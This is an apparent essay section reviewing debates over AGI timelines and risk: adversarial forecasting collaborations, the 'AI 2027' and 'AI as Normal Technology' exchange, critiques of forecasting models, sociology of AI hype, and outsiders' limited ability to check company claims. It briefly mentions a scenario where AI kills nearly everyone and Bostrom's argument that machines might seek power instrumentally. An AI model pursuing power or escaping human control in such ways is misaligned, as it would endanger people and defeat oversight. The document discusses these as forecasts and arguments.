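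The two starting points can turn similar judgements into opposite conclusions. Suppose a sceptic thinks humanity will die out only if four independent things all go wrong, and gives each a 30 per cent chance. The risk is then 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent. A concerned participant may give each the same chance of going wrong, but think all four must go right for humanity to survive. The chance of survival is then 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent, and the risk is about 76 per cent. They disagree only about whether one failure would be enough. They could usefully discuss that question, but a general argument about whether multi-step stories are believable would hide it.

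Even agreement about a large event might not have helped settle the dispute. The median concerned participant gave a 43 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2 per cent. When asked what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe, ten of the 22 participants said the risk would be higher, eight said it would be lower and four saw no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

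### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Both essays appeared in April 2025, and many readers came to treat them as rivals. In "AI 2027", by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two co-authors, a fictional American company automates programming early in 2027 and uses huge numbers of AI copies to improve AI. Research speeds up so much that superintelligence arrives within about a year, during a race with China. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, people slow down in time to keep control. The essay's central claim is that once AI can do AI research, human researchers will no longer limit the pace of progress.

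In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will bring change as gradually as electricity did. They think separate limits apply to how fast people can invent methods, build useful products with them and adopt those products. Although they don't consider AI trivial or safe, they think people can keep control of it through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They also think society should prepare to withstand accidents and misuse rather than rely entirely on preventing one catastrophe.

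In July 2025 Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology with Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic. They looked for near-term predictions on which the two sides strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a statement of their shared views, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Narayanan joined them in revising it. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

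The most useful agreement between the two sides concerns "strong AGI", defined as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", accept that AI will be a fairly normal technology until it reaches roughly that level. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their own view will have failed if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within ten years. They don't expect this, because they think a system can acquire such abilities only through long contact with the real world, which limits the pace of progress. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 more years. Kokotajlo gave a median date of 2030 for strong AGI, Larsen 2033 and Lifland 2035.

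This answers a question that the comparison of Legg's forecast with Narayanan and Kapoor's left open. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that no laboratory can build a machine that could do everything and then release it, not that firms and laws would hold such a machine back. An AI researcher and someone who studies how people learn a trade could both help test that belief.

The shared predictions were mostly about the years up to 2029, and some can already be compared with events.

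| What both sides expected | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| By 2027 or 2028, AI may beat human experts on the main existing tests | Well on the way. By the end of 2025 the best score on RE-Bench was already above its human experts' baseline |
| Before strong AGI, AI will speed up research, but not dramatically | Disputable. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before |
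| At the end of 2029, AI may still fail at simple errands such as booking a flight | Open |
| In early 2029, people will still do most jobs | True so far |
| In early 2029, AI will not be able to discover new science independently | Already wrong, at least for mathematics |

The last of these predictions failed within ten months of publication, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that people chose the problem and that the agents relied on a method mathematicians had developed, but human scientists get credit for discoveries they make in the same way. A stronger objection is that mathematics isn't an experimental science. A proof needs no laboratory, patients or customers, so the real-world delays they emphasise hardly apply to it. Their explanation of why progress will be slow could therefore still be right, even though this prediction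 was wrong. An AI that independently discovered and tested a new drug would be stronger evidence against that explanation.

The failed prediction also shows that a claim can be wrong even when opponents agree on it. Both sides erred in the same direction, as the panels and tournaments had. People naturally trust this kind of agreement because neither side has an obvious motive to concede the claim. The "AI 2027" side deserves some credit for having agreed "only barely".

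Several of the other agreements are weaker than they look, because the authors agreed only that something was possible or wouldn't surprise them. Two people can both call an outcome possible even if one gives it a 10 per cent chance and the other 60 per cent. The Asterisk essay gives almost no probabilities, so nobody can calculate the value of its cruxes as Rosenberg and colleagues did. A reader asked in the comments what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The authors had promised to keep working together on measures that could distinguish the two futures early, but hadn't yet named any.

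### Why not split the difference?

Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that it is hard to find a middle position between the two camps. They describe "AI as Normal Technology" as a worldview that combines a description of present AI, a prediction and a recommendation about how to treat it. Someone who thinks that AI's power depends on the access people give it will also tend to expect slow change and trust ordinary safeguards. Combining one worldview's prediction with the other's safeguards can produce a position that neither set of reasons supports.

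They also think the policies conflict. People who fear an uncontrollable superintelligence often want to limit the most powerful models to a few closely watched organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to find and fix weaknesses, so partly carrying out such a policy could do harm without preventing the catastrophe.

Their argument works better against compromise on the facts than against uncertainty. A reader can give one view a 70 per cent chance and the other 30 per cent without believing in a third, half-normal future. Many policies also make sense under either view. Both sides in the Asterisk essay want AI companies to disclose more, independent auditors to test their models, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments that employ people who understand the technology. They agree that AI should not control critical systems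 and that a secret, rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous. Most of these measures would help people find out which view is right, which may be why both sides can support them. Restrictions on who may build or own a powerful model are much harder to agree on.

RAND, which once hired Dreyfus, has also looked for common ground. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want to turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity will need a way of living alongside it that leaves people with meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to develop it. A summary of the paper on a Fudan University website (*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, 2026) describes the opposing camps as people who insist on rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential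 threat. It says their quarrel often obscures a more important question, which is what humanity must keep in reserve.

On this diagnosis, debates stall because people argue about whether to be for or against AI before asking what any acceptable future would require. The success of the joint essay's policy list fits this diagnosis. But Narayanan and Kapoor belong to neither camp, and they would probably ask why a normal technology needs a new security architecture. Agreeing on goals can postpone the argument about forecasts, but governments would still have to decide how much to spend and how soon.

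### Two corrections from outside

Some of the most productive exchanges began with unsolicited critiques. In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model behind the dates in "AI 2027". Part of the model extrapolated METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. One version, which was given considerable weight in the forecast, assumed that each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. One argument for this assumption is that someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one. METR's doubling time has also become shorter.

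titotal pointed out what this assumption does to the arithmetic. Suppose the first doubling takes five months. The time needed for all the later doublings, however many there are, has a limit:

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

On the forecast's curve, AI can complete tasks of infinite length after 50 months, and the starting point hardly affects the date. Tasks get about a thousand times longer in the first 33 months and a billion times longer in 48. If AI had started with tasks a million times shorter, it would therefore reach the 33-month level only about 15 months later. With a steady doubling every five months, the same change would delay it by 100 months. Much of the early date therefore came from the chosen shape of the curve rather than from measurements of what AI could do.

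titotal also found places where the computer code didn't match the published description, and objected to the assumptions about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the programming itself. Lifland replied at length for the forecasters. He accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model and its description, but defended accelerating growth as plausible and rough models as better than none. In December 2025 the group released a new model, which put the full automation of programming about three years later than the old one had, mostly because it assumed less help from AI along the way.

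That was a success for an outside critic, but it didn't show that the original dates were wrong, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. METR later found that AI was probably already speeding up Anthropic's progress, so the first model may have been closer to the truth on that point than its replacement.

The critique required mathematics, the patience to read someone else's code, and some experience of how models go wrong, but not access to an AI company or experience training language models. A reader who could sum a geometric series could have found the problem with the curve, but checking the code required programming skills.

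Correcting the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's first report took even less specialised knowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute had written that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader on an online forum noticed that the question had asked what percentage of panel members would, in 2030, choose each scenario (slow, moderate or rapid) as the closest to reality.

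The reader first objected that the closest of three scenarios may still not be very close, and the institute agreed to add this qualification. The reader then realised that the answers might not be probabilities. An expert might be certain that 23 per cent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and that most of the rest will choose the moderate one. That expert answers 23 per cent but sees no chance that the rapid scenario will get the most votes. Another expert might think there is a 23 per cent chance that everyone will choose the rapid scenario and a 77 per cent chance that nobody will. That expert's average is also 23 per cent, which in this case is the probability of a rapid result.

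titotal took up the point with the institute and published a full explanation, and the institute changed the wording. Finding this mistake took careful reading of the question and an understanding of what a percentage refers to. Someone trained in philosophy, law or survey research might well have caught it, and none of them would have needed to know how a language model works.

### What worked, and who wasn't there

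The adversarial collaboration took roughly 1,200 hours of its participants' time and hardly changed their views, whereas a few paragraphs on a forum led to changes in the panel's report within weeks. The forum critics had a much easier task because they could point to a sentence and a survey question that didn't match. The organisers could check this without giving up any belief about AI. The objections titotal raised to the code could be checked in the same way, but titotal's doubts about the growth curve were partly a matter of judgement, and Lifland conceded less on those.

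The forecasters also helped by publishing enough for strangers to find their mistakes. "AI 2027" had public code, and the institute had printed its questions. A columnist who calls AGI a fantasy, or an executive who says it is two years away, usually gives a critic much less to check. Willingness to make corrections matters too, and these forecasters had staked their reputations on being open about their reasoning, while others might have ignored an anonymous blogger.

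The larger exchanges succeeded in a different way, by showing people what they were really arguing about, such as whether one failure would be enough for a catastrophe, or whether AI can acquire the skills of a profession without practising it. This is useful even if nobody changes a forecast. It seems to require people who will state an opponent's case in terms the opponent accepts, and it goes better when they give probabilities, because two people can agree that something is "possible" and still disagree widely about how likely it is.

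Nearly everyone in these exchanges was a forecaster, a computer scientist or an AI researcher, or worked with numbers in some other way. Nobody took part as a historian, a philosopher, a sociologist or a journalist, although some of the anonymous superforecasters may have had such a background. Critics like Mark O'Connell and Freddie deBoer were absent, so these cases are much better evidence on whether technical sceptics and forecasters can judge each other than on whether non-technical critics can join in.

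Their absence also affected the arguments. Participants in the adversarial collaboration reasoned from the speed of past technologies and from what happened to other species when humans arrived, with no specialist in either subject to correct them. One concerned participant lowered an estimate from 22.9 to 17.5 per cent after finding evidence that *Homo sapiens* had done less to wipe out other human species than the participant had thought. An archaeologist could have supplied this evidence at the start. It was one of the few times in the project that someone changed their mind because they learned a new fact.

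## Studies of how expectations about AGI are made and promoted

Sociologists took no visible part in those exchanges, but several have studied the people who make and repeat promises about AI. They have interviewed researchers, searched archives and read company leaders' essays line by line. Much of this work is hostile to AI companies. It mostly concerns what people say and do, so readers can check many of its claims without technical knowledge.

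### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations is the study of how claims about future technology attract money, people and attention in the present. A promise can change what people do long before anyone knows whether it is true. Harro van Lente, a Dutch sociologist who helped to found the field, described a cycle that runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers or companies promise that a technology will do something valuable.
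2. The promise attracts investors, staff and public support.
3. Rivals start similar projects because they can't afford to miss out if the promise comes true.
4. Funders and managers come to expect the promised result, and anyone who isn't working towards it looks out of date.

By the fourth step, people who privately doubt the promise may have to repeat it in their grant applications.

### What specialists said in private

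*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, combines documents from earlier AI booms with interviews of 25 AI specialists in Britain, held between 2017 and 2019. At that time, celebrities such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were shaping public debate about AI more than the people developing it. Many of the specialists complained that exaggerated hopes and fears harmed their research, but many also admitted that they exaggerated a little themselves when they needed money.

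One of them, whom Galanos calls Dalia Virtualia (all the names are pseudonyms), described a psychologist who wanted to use a desktop robot with autistic children. She and her fellow engineers warned him not to promise that it would recognise speech, because the technology didn't work on children's voices. But the reviewers in an internal competition wouldn't approve his proposal without that promise. She said they were social scientists who didn't know what was feasible.

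A construction engineer said that reviewers would reject a proposal for "traditional machine learning" because they wouldn't consider it AI, although machine learning is a branch of AI. A computer-vision researcher formerly at a large technology company wondered whether firms that saw their rivals hiring were opening AI laboratories "just in case". Another interviewee described scientists who advise a research council to fund a topic, supply the wording for its call for proposals, and then win the money.

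Some funders do not reward exaggeration. A specialist in conversational AI said that reviewers for Britain's engineering research council would object if she oversold her work. She added that she had never won a grant from the European Research Council because it wanted more visionary projects.

The specialists also disagreed about why their predecessors had promised so much. One thought that the founders of AI had made "motivational statements", which outsiders mistook for predictions. That doesn't fit Herbert Simon very well, since he gave a deadline of ten years and later defended his claims as futurology. Another said that the early researchers were honest and excited, and learned how hard the problems were only by trying to solve them. If so, people can overpromise without a financial motive.

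Galanos also questions the usual story of "AI winters", because much of the work continued under other names. In the 1980s the British government's Alvey programme spent heavily on AI but called it "intelligent knowledge-based systems", because the Lighthill report had damaged AI's name. An interviewee recalled that "people in AI hated" the new name, "but we still took the money". This continuity is a reason not to treat the history of AI as a regular cycle of hype and collapse that can be used to predict the next collapse.

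Many of the interviewees worked at one robotics centre that two universities shared, and most depended on public grants. Their accounts are good evidence of how academics raise money, but much weaker evidence of what executives at OpenAI or Anthropic privately believe. The accounts also mostly concern modest projects, and someone who exaggerates what a classroom robot can do may still have a sober opinion of AGI.

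Researchers can also have an interest in making modest claims. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) traces their public complaints about hype to at least the 1980s and links them to a fear that disappointed funders would withdraw. In 1987 and 1988 DARPA, the American military's research agency, interviewed hundreds of researchers for a 600-page report on neural networks. The report discussed the hype cautiously and was presented as dispassionate, partly to make a case for military funding.

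### Deep hype

Ordinary hype tends to collapse when a product disappoints. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) proposes that AGI hype lasts because its promoters promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so almost nobody can prove them wrong now. The paper calls this kind of long-lasting overpromising "deep hype".

Belsunces Gonçalves draws on public statements and documents from AGI's leading promoters to identify nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Each kind of uncertainty allows promoters to make promises. For example, investors could invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI in April 2025, in what was then the largest private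 funding round for a technology start-up, without agreeing on what AGI meant.

According to the paper, "sociotechnical fictions" connect all this. These are imagined things that people in science and technology describe through forecasts, prototypes and metaphors as if they were already on their way. Unlike a novel, a company's technical document isn't openly fiction. In *Sociotechnical Fictions*, which introduced the term, the same author says that fiction in this sense needn't be false, and that even a scientific hypothesis is partly fictional. The examples include cloud computing, which exists, and the blood-testing company Theranos, whose technology didn't work, so calling AGI a sociotechnical fiction doesn't tell us which of the two it resembles.

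The idea of deep hype fits some claims very well, such as Demis Hassabis's claim that AGI could help us "colonize the galaxy", which nobody will be able to check for a very long time. But it fits dated forecasts badly. Belsunces Gonçalves cites Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028 among the shifting timelines that supposedly often reflect funding cycles. Legg's date has hardly shifted since then, and we will be able to check it in about two years.

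It's also hard to see what would count against the theory. It can explain near dates as a way to create urgency and distant dates as a way to avoid accountability. Promises of abundance and warnings of extinction both become ways to attract investors. Altman's requests for regulation and the investor Marc Andreessen's attacks on it both become ways for technology's leaders to gain influence. Each of these explanations may be true, but a theory that can explain every possible statement doesn't help a reader distinguish an honest forecast from a sales pitch.

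The paper's argument contains at least one factual error that any reader can find by checking the dates. The paper dates a US Senate hearing on AI to 16 May 2023, but places an open letter of 22 March 2023 "six days after the hearing". The letter came nearly two months earlier, so the hearing can't have helped to prompt it.

### Is AGI "not technically feasible"?

The introduction to *Deep Hype* describes the feasibility of AGI as controversial. The discussion section calls AGI a sociotechnical fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", but nothing between the two sections justifies this stronger claim.

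The claim rests on five works published between 2019 and 2025. In one, the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland revives Hubert Dreyfus's argument that computers can't have general intelligence because they don't live in the world as we do. But elsewhere in the paper, Belsunces Gonçalves cites the same five works for a narrower claim, that current methods can't produce AGI, and mentions two AI researchers who believe that language models have already achieved it.

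"Not technically feasible" could mean three things. The first is that nobody has built AGI yet, and whether that is true depends on the definition. Chen and colleagues think somebody has, while the best system Hendrycks and colleagues scored in 2025 was little more than halfway to AGI by their test. The second is that today's methods will never be enough. Many AI researchers have thought so, but even if they are right, another method might work. The third is that no machine could ever have general intelligence, which needs an argument that covers every machine anyone might build.

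The results of 2026 have made all three harder to defend, though not equally. In September OpenAI's agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem, and in November a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, both with computer-checked proofs. These results count strongly against the view that AI can only rearrange what people have already worked out, although people supplied important ideas for both. They don't show that AI can learn a job over several years. The introduction's word "controversial" is still accurate, but the flat denial in the discussion looks considerably weaker than it did when the paper appeared in August 2025.

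Alfred Nordmann complained that enthusiasts turn "if" into "when" halfway through an argument, and a critic here has made a similar move by turning "perhaps not" into "not". *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) blames AI researchers for much of the hype, which it defines as claims about AI's performance or capabilities that are supported by neither sound experiments nor rigorous theory. By that definition, an unsupported claim that AGI is impossible also looks like hype.

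The paper's account of investment doesn't depend on whether AGI can be built. Investors committed enormous sums to it without having defined it.

### Two chief executives, four moves

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looks at much less material in much more detail. It consists of two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about 1,000 words, and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is roughly ten times as long. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading that asks how an author's choice of words, including what the author leaves out, supports a claim to authority. Both essays make the same four moves:

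| Move | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Disowning the role of prophet, then playing it | Concedes in a sentence that there will be "high-stakes challenges", then returns to the benefits | Criticises leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts the end of most diseases |
| Making AGI seem inevitable | Presents the "Intelligence Age" as the successor to the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages | Says AI will speed humanity towards values it was already approaching |
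| Admitting problems without giving up the optimism | Says jobs will change, but nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter | Lists five limits on progress, but still expects 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 |
| Making the company seem necessary without advertising it | Uses "we" for all of humanity | Hardly mentions Anthropic |

Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or obligations to investors. Barkett finds the similarity surprising because rival companies have good reason to sound different, and concludes that it comes partly from their shared position. Companies that want to build something so powerful with little regulation need the public to see them as its natural guardians.

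Barkett accepts that imitation or shared commercial pressure may also explain part of the similarity. It may also be that anyone who writes hopefully about the distant future makes these moves. In 2005, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Ray Kurzweil was already presenting the merger of humans and machines as the next stage of history. Comparing these essays with others by enthusiasts who don't run AI companies would help separate the effect of the job from that of the genre.

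Readers can check this kind of analysis against the essays themselves. For example, to show that Amodei's numbers are rhetorical, Barkett quotes him as open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but the quotation stops mid-sentence. Amodei goes on to say that he is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time. The limits he describes do restrict his forecast, though perhaps not by enough.

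Barkett argues that two company leaders, Altman and Amodei, shouldn't decide by themselves which futures everyone else discusses. The point "is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong" about AGI, and the analysis doesn't measure whether the essays persuade anyone.

### How the AI safety community checks its claims

People who warn about AI have their own institutions. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members draw on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Ahmed and colleagues examine four of the community's activities: web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

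They argue that these activities reinforce one another. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, take the community's careers advice, join an AI company and then read safety research on the same forum. The same few donors may fund several of these stages. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many such projects through the FTX Future Fund, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt later that year.

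Goldman warned that agreement among many experts adds little evidence unless they formed their views at least partly independently. His warning applies to AGI forecasts because one community trains the researchers, makes the forecasts and awards the prizes. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk is a mild example, since the foundation that paid for it also recommended some of the participants who were concerned about the risk.

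The community tries to find its own mistakes. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of AI risk or timelines, although the fund collapsed within two months. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety researchers, includes a question about the field's biggest mistakes, and the interviewer asked people not to defer to others' opinions. Forum readers also found errors in the expert panel's first report within weeks, which is faster than most academic journals find them.

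Forum readers are good at finding a wrong formula or a misread question, but they are less likely to notice an assumption that nearly all of them share or a historical comparison that a specialist would reject. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building a separate intellectual community, AI safety researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but may have lost some of its strengths. Regular review by historians, economists and sociologists would be one way to recover those strengths.

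### Criti-hype and the ideologies behind AGI

Critics can spread hype too. In 2021, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype", as *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) puts it. Such critics accept a company's claims about what its product can do, but call the result terrible instead of wonderful.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of emotion AI, software that supposedly detects people's feelings. Campaigners who warn that it will enable mass emotional manipulation imply that it works, which helps manufacturers sell it for uses such as hiring, where it can do harm because it doesn't work. The wording of a warning can have a similar effect. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that describing AI in human terms helps create the misperceptions that hype depends on, and people who fear AI use this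 language as freely as people who sell it.

The charge of criti-hype is fair only if the company's claim is false. Fears that convincing fakes would flood the 2024 elections now look like criti-hype, because that didn't happen. But a critic who said in 2025 that AI would soon find serious flaws in widely used software was repeating what companies said, and was right. Critics therefore have to find out what the system can do, or ask someone who knows. If they dismiss every such claim, they risk becoming the "denialists" Yascha Mounk complains about.

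Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, trace the goal of building AGI to seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL. They are transhumanism, which favours enhancing human beings with technology; extropianism, an early and optimistic version of transhumanism; singularitarianism, which expects runaway technological progress; cosmism, which hopes to spread minds through space; rationalism, here meaning a community devoted to better reasoning; effective altruism; and longtermism.

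According to Gebru and Torres, the values behind these movements come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, which aimed to "improve" the population by controlling who had children. They argue that its discriminatory attitudes survive, and that companies use words such as "safety" to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks rather than AGI.

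In a reply for the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan calls TESCREAL a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the label is informative. It helps explain why the same people so often turn up in discussions of AGI, life extension and space settlement, but it's much less useful for predicting what they want to do about AGI. Ben Goertzel, whose 2007 book helped establish the term "AGI", opposes regulating the technology, while Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to shut down its development.

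The history doesn't settle whether AGI is possible or dangerous either. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, but correlation is still a valid method. Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that values carry over more easily than formulas do, so the history might still matter to what companies build and for whom. An engineer could accept their recommendation to build systems for defined tasks without knowing the history of TESCREAL, because it is easier to write a safety test for software that reads X-rays than for a system that is supposed to do anything.

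Critics who speculate about motives can also neglect the argument they mean to refute. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) links AI speculation to "infantile fantasies of omnipotence" and objects that software with a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a machine might seek power as a means to almost any other purpose. Bostrom's argument may be wrong too, but Grba's objection doesn't address it.

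### What an interest can explain

Many of these studies suggest, or readers take them to suggest, that people believe in AGI because they gain from believing in it. To see how much this should lower our confidence, suppose that a chief executive would predict AGI within five years 95 per cent of the time if it were coming by then and 90 per cent of the time if it weren't. A listener who had put the chance of AGI within five years at 10 per cent should raise it to about 10.5 per cent after hearing the prediction. The prediction is almost worthless as evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to lower the estimate.

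Some people have also given up jobs or risked money to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take the shares back. Among critics, Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, though Google said she had resigned. Sacrifices like these show that people are sincere but not who is right, since Hinton and Gebru disagree about which dangers matter most.

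Critics also have careers and audiences. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, which summarizes a 2024 piece by Vinsel, reports his complaint that academics who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest fashionable invention instead of what is hurting people now. A scholar who writes about AGI will probably find more readers than one who writes about faulty benefits software. These interests are a reason to discount critics' claims a little, just as a company's interests are a reason to discount its forecasts, though critics have far less money at stake.

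Studies of expectations are good at explaining why a claim about AGI spreads. They can show who funded it, who felt obliged to join in, and which doubts people left out of their funding applications. They usually can't show whether the claim is true, but its spread can affect whether it comes true. Promises about AGI have attracted money for a great deal of computing power, which has helped improve AI. The hype may therefore have brought AGI closer, so exposing it doesn't by itself refute the forecasts.

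Money can make a promise come true only if what was promised is possible. Chip makers turned Moore's law into a shared timetable and kept to it for decades, spending heavily for fear of falling behind. Theranos raised about $700 million on the promise of running many tests on a few drops of blood, and the pharmacy chain Walgreens signed up partly for fear that a rival would do so first. A sociologist could have described both promises in much the same terms while they were spreading. Somebody had to compare Theranos's results with those of an ordinary laboratory to learn that its promise was false.

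## Evidence that only insiders hold

Several of the most important claims about AI in late 2026 concern models that companies haven't released. Outsiders can't test these models, although they could check Theranos's results. A computer scientist at a university can hardly judge the claims better than a historian can, because neither has seen the evidence. But outsiders can check some of these claims more fully than others.

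| Claim made in 2026 | Who can check it | What everyone else takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased OpenAI model proved these theorems | Anyone, where the proof comes as code | Almost nothing about whether the proof is valid |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before | METR, which saw internal data | METR's reading of evidence it can't publish |
| AI has found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | A few government agencies | What the weaknesses are and how much they matter |
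| The companies' strongest models are too dangerous to release | Their own staff | Nearly everything |

### Proofs that anyone can check

Mathematicians rarely have time to verify every result their own work relies on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" and explains how Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, helps to remove it. Suppose, for example, that someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even.

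1. They define "even" in code: a number n is even if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k.
2. They write the theorem in the same language: if a and b are even, then a + b is even.
3. They write the proof. If a = 2j and b = 2k, then a + b = 2j + 2k = 2(j + k), so j + k is the whole number that the definition requires.
4. A program called the kernel goes through the proof. It accepts a step only if the step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic or a result it has already accepted.

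If the author had written 2(j − k) by mistake, the kernel would have rejected the proof. The kernel processes only the code, so it doesn't matter whether the author is a professor, a fraud or an AI model. Anyone can download the code and run the check again. The kernel could contain a mistake, but it is small enough for experts to inspect. People can also export a proof and check it with a different program, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), pointed out in his talk *Lean*.

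On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code. Outsiders could therefore check roughly 325 manuscripts without access to the model, while specialists had to read the others. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch, a news site about errors and misconduct in research, reported that month. That is a low rate, but one day is a short time to read so many papers.

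A valid proof can prove the wrong statement. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then looks for a proof, which a separate program checks. The translation is the weak point. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the translation left out "prime", the checker would accept a trivial proof, since every such number is obviously the sum of two smaller ones. An expert has to read the formal statement to catch such errors, but this takes much less work than reading the proof. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, while a proof could take millions.

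Mathematicians also have to decide whether a theorem matters and why it is true. In 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had small doubts about one of his own proofs and challenged others to formalise it. Johan Commelin led a team that did so and found only minor mistakes. According to de Moura, the team did this without fully understanding the proof.

People also have to settle who deserves credit for a proof, because the Lean check doesn't test whether its steps are original. Vidmar (2026) reports in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* that two mathematicians recognised their own arguments, uncited, in the ten Lean-checked proofs OpenAI published in August 2026.

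A correct proof is also poor evidence of how often the model succeeds. Willison noticed that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had tried before publishing the ten. OpenAI acknowledged that, for an earlier set of problems, First Proof, people had selected some of its answers as the best of a few attempts. The October release was more informative. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, which means it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. But the 4,000 figure describes what happened inside OpenAI, so outsiders have to take it on trust even if they have checked every proof.

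### What METR saw at Anthropic

No program can check whether AI is speeding up a company's research. In August 2026 Anthropic let METR, the organisation behind the trend in task lengths, investigate the question inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. Over eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, METR interviewed some 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, though METR didn't have unrestricted access to the models themselves, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

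METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. Its main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

| How METR made the comparison | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
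| The same, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 per cent without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. But it found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

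Readers can't check much of this evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research.

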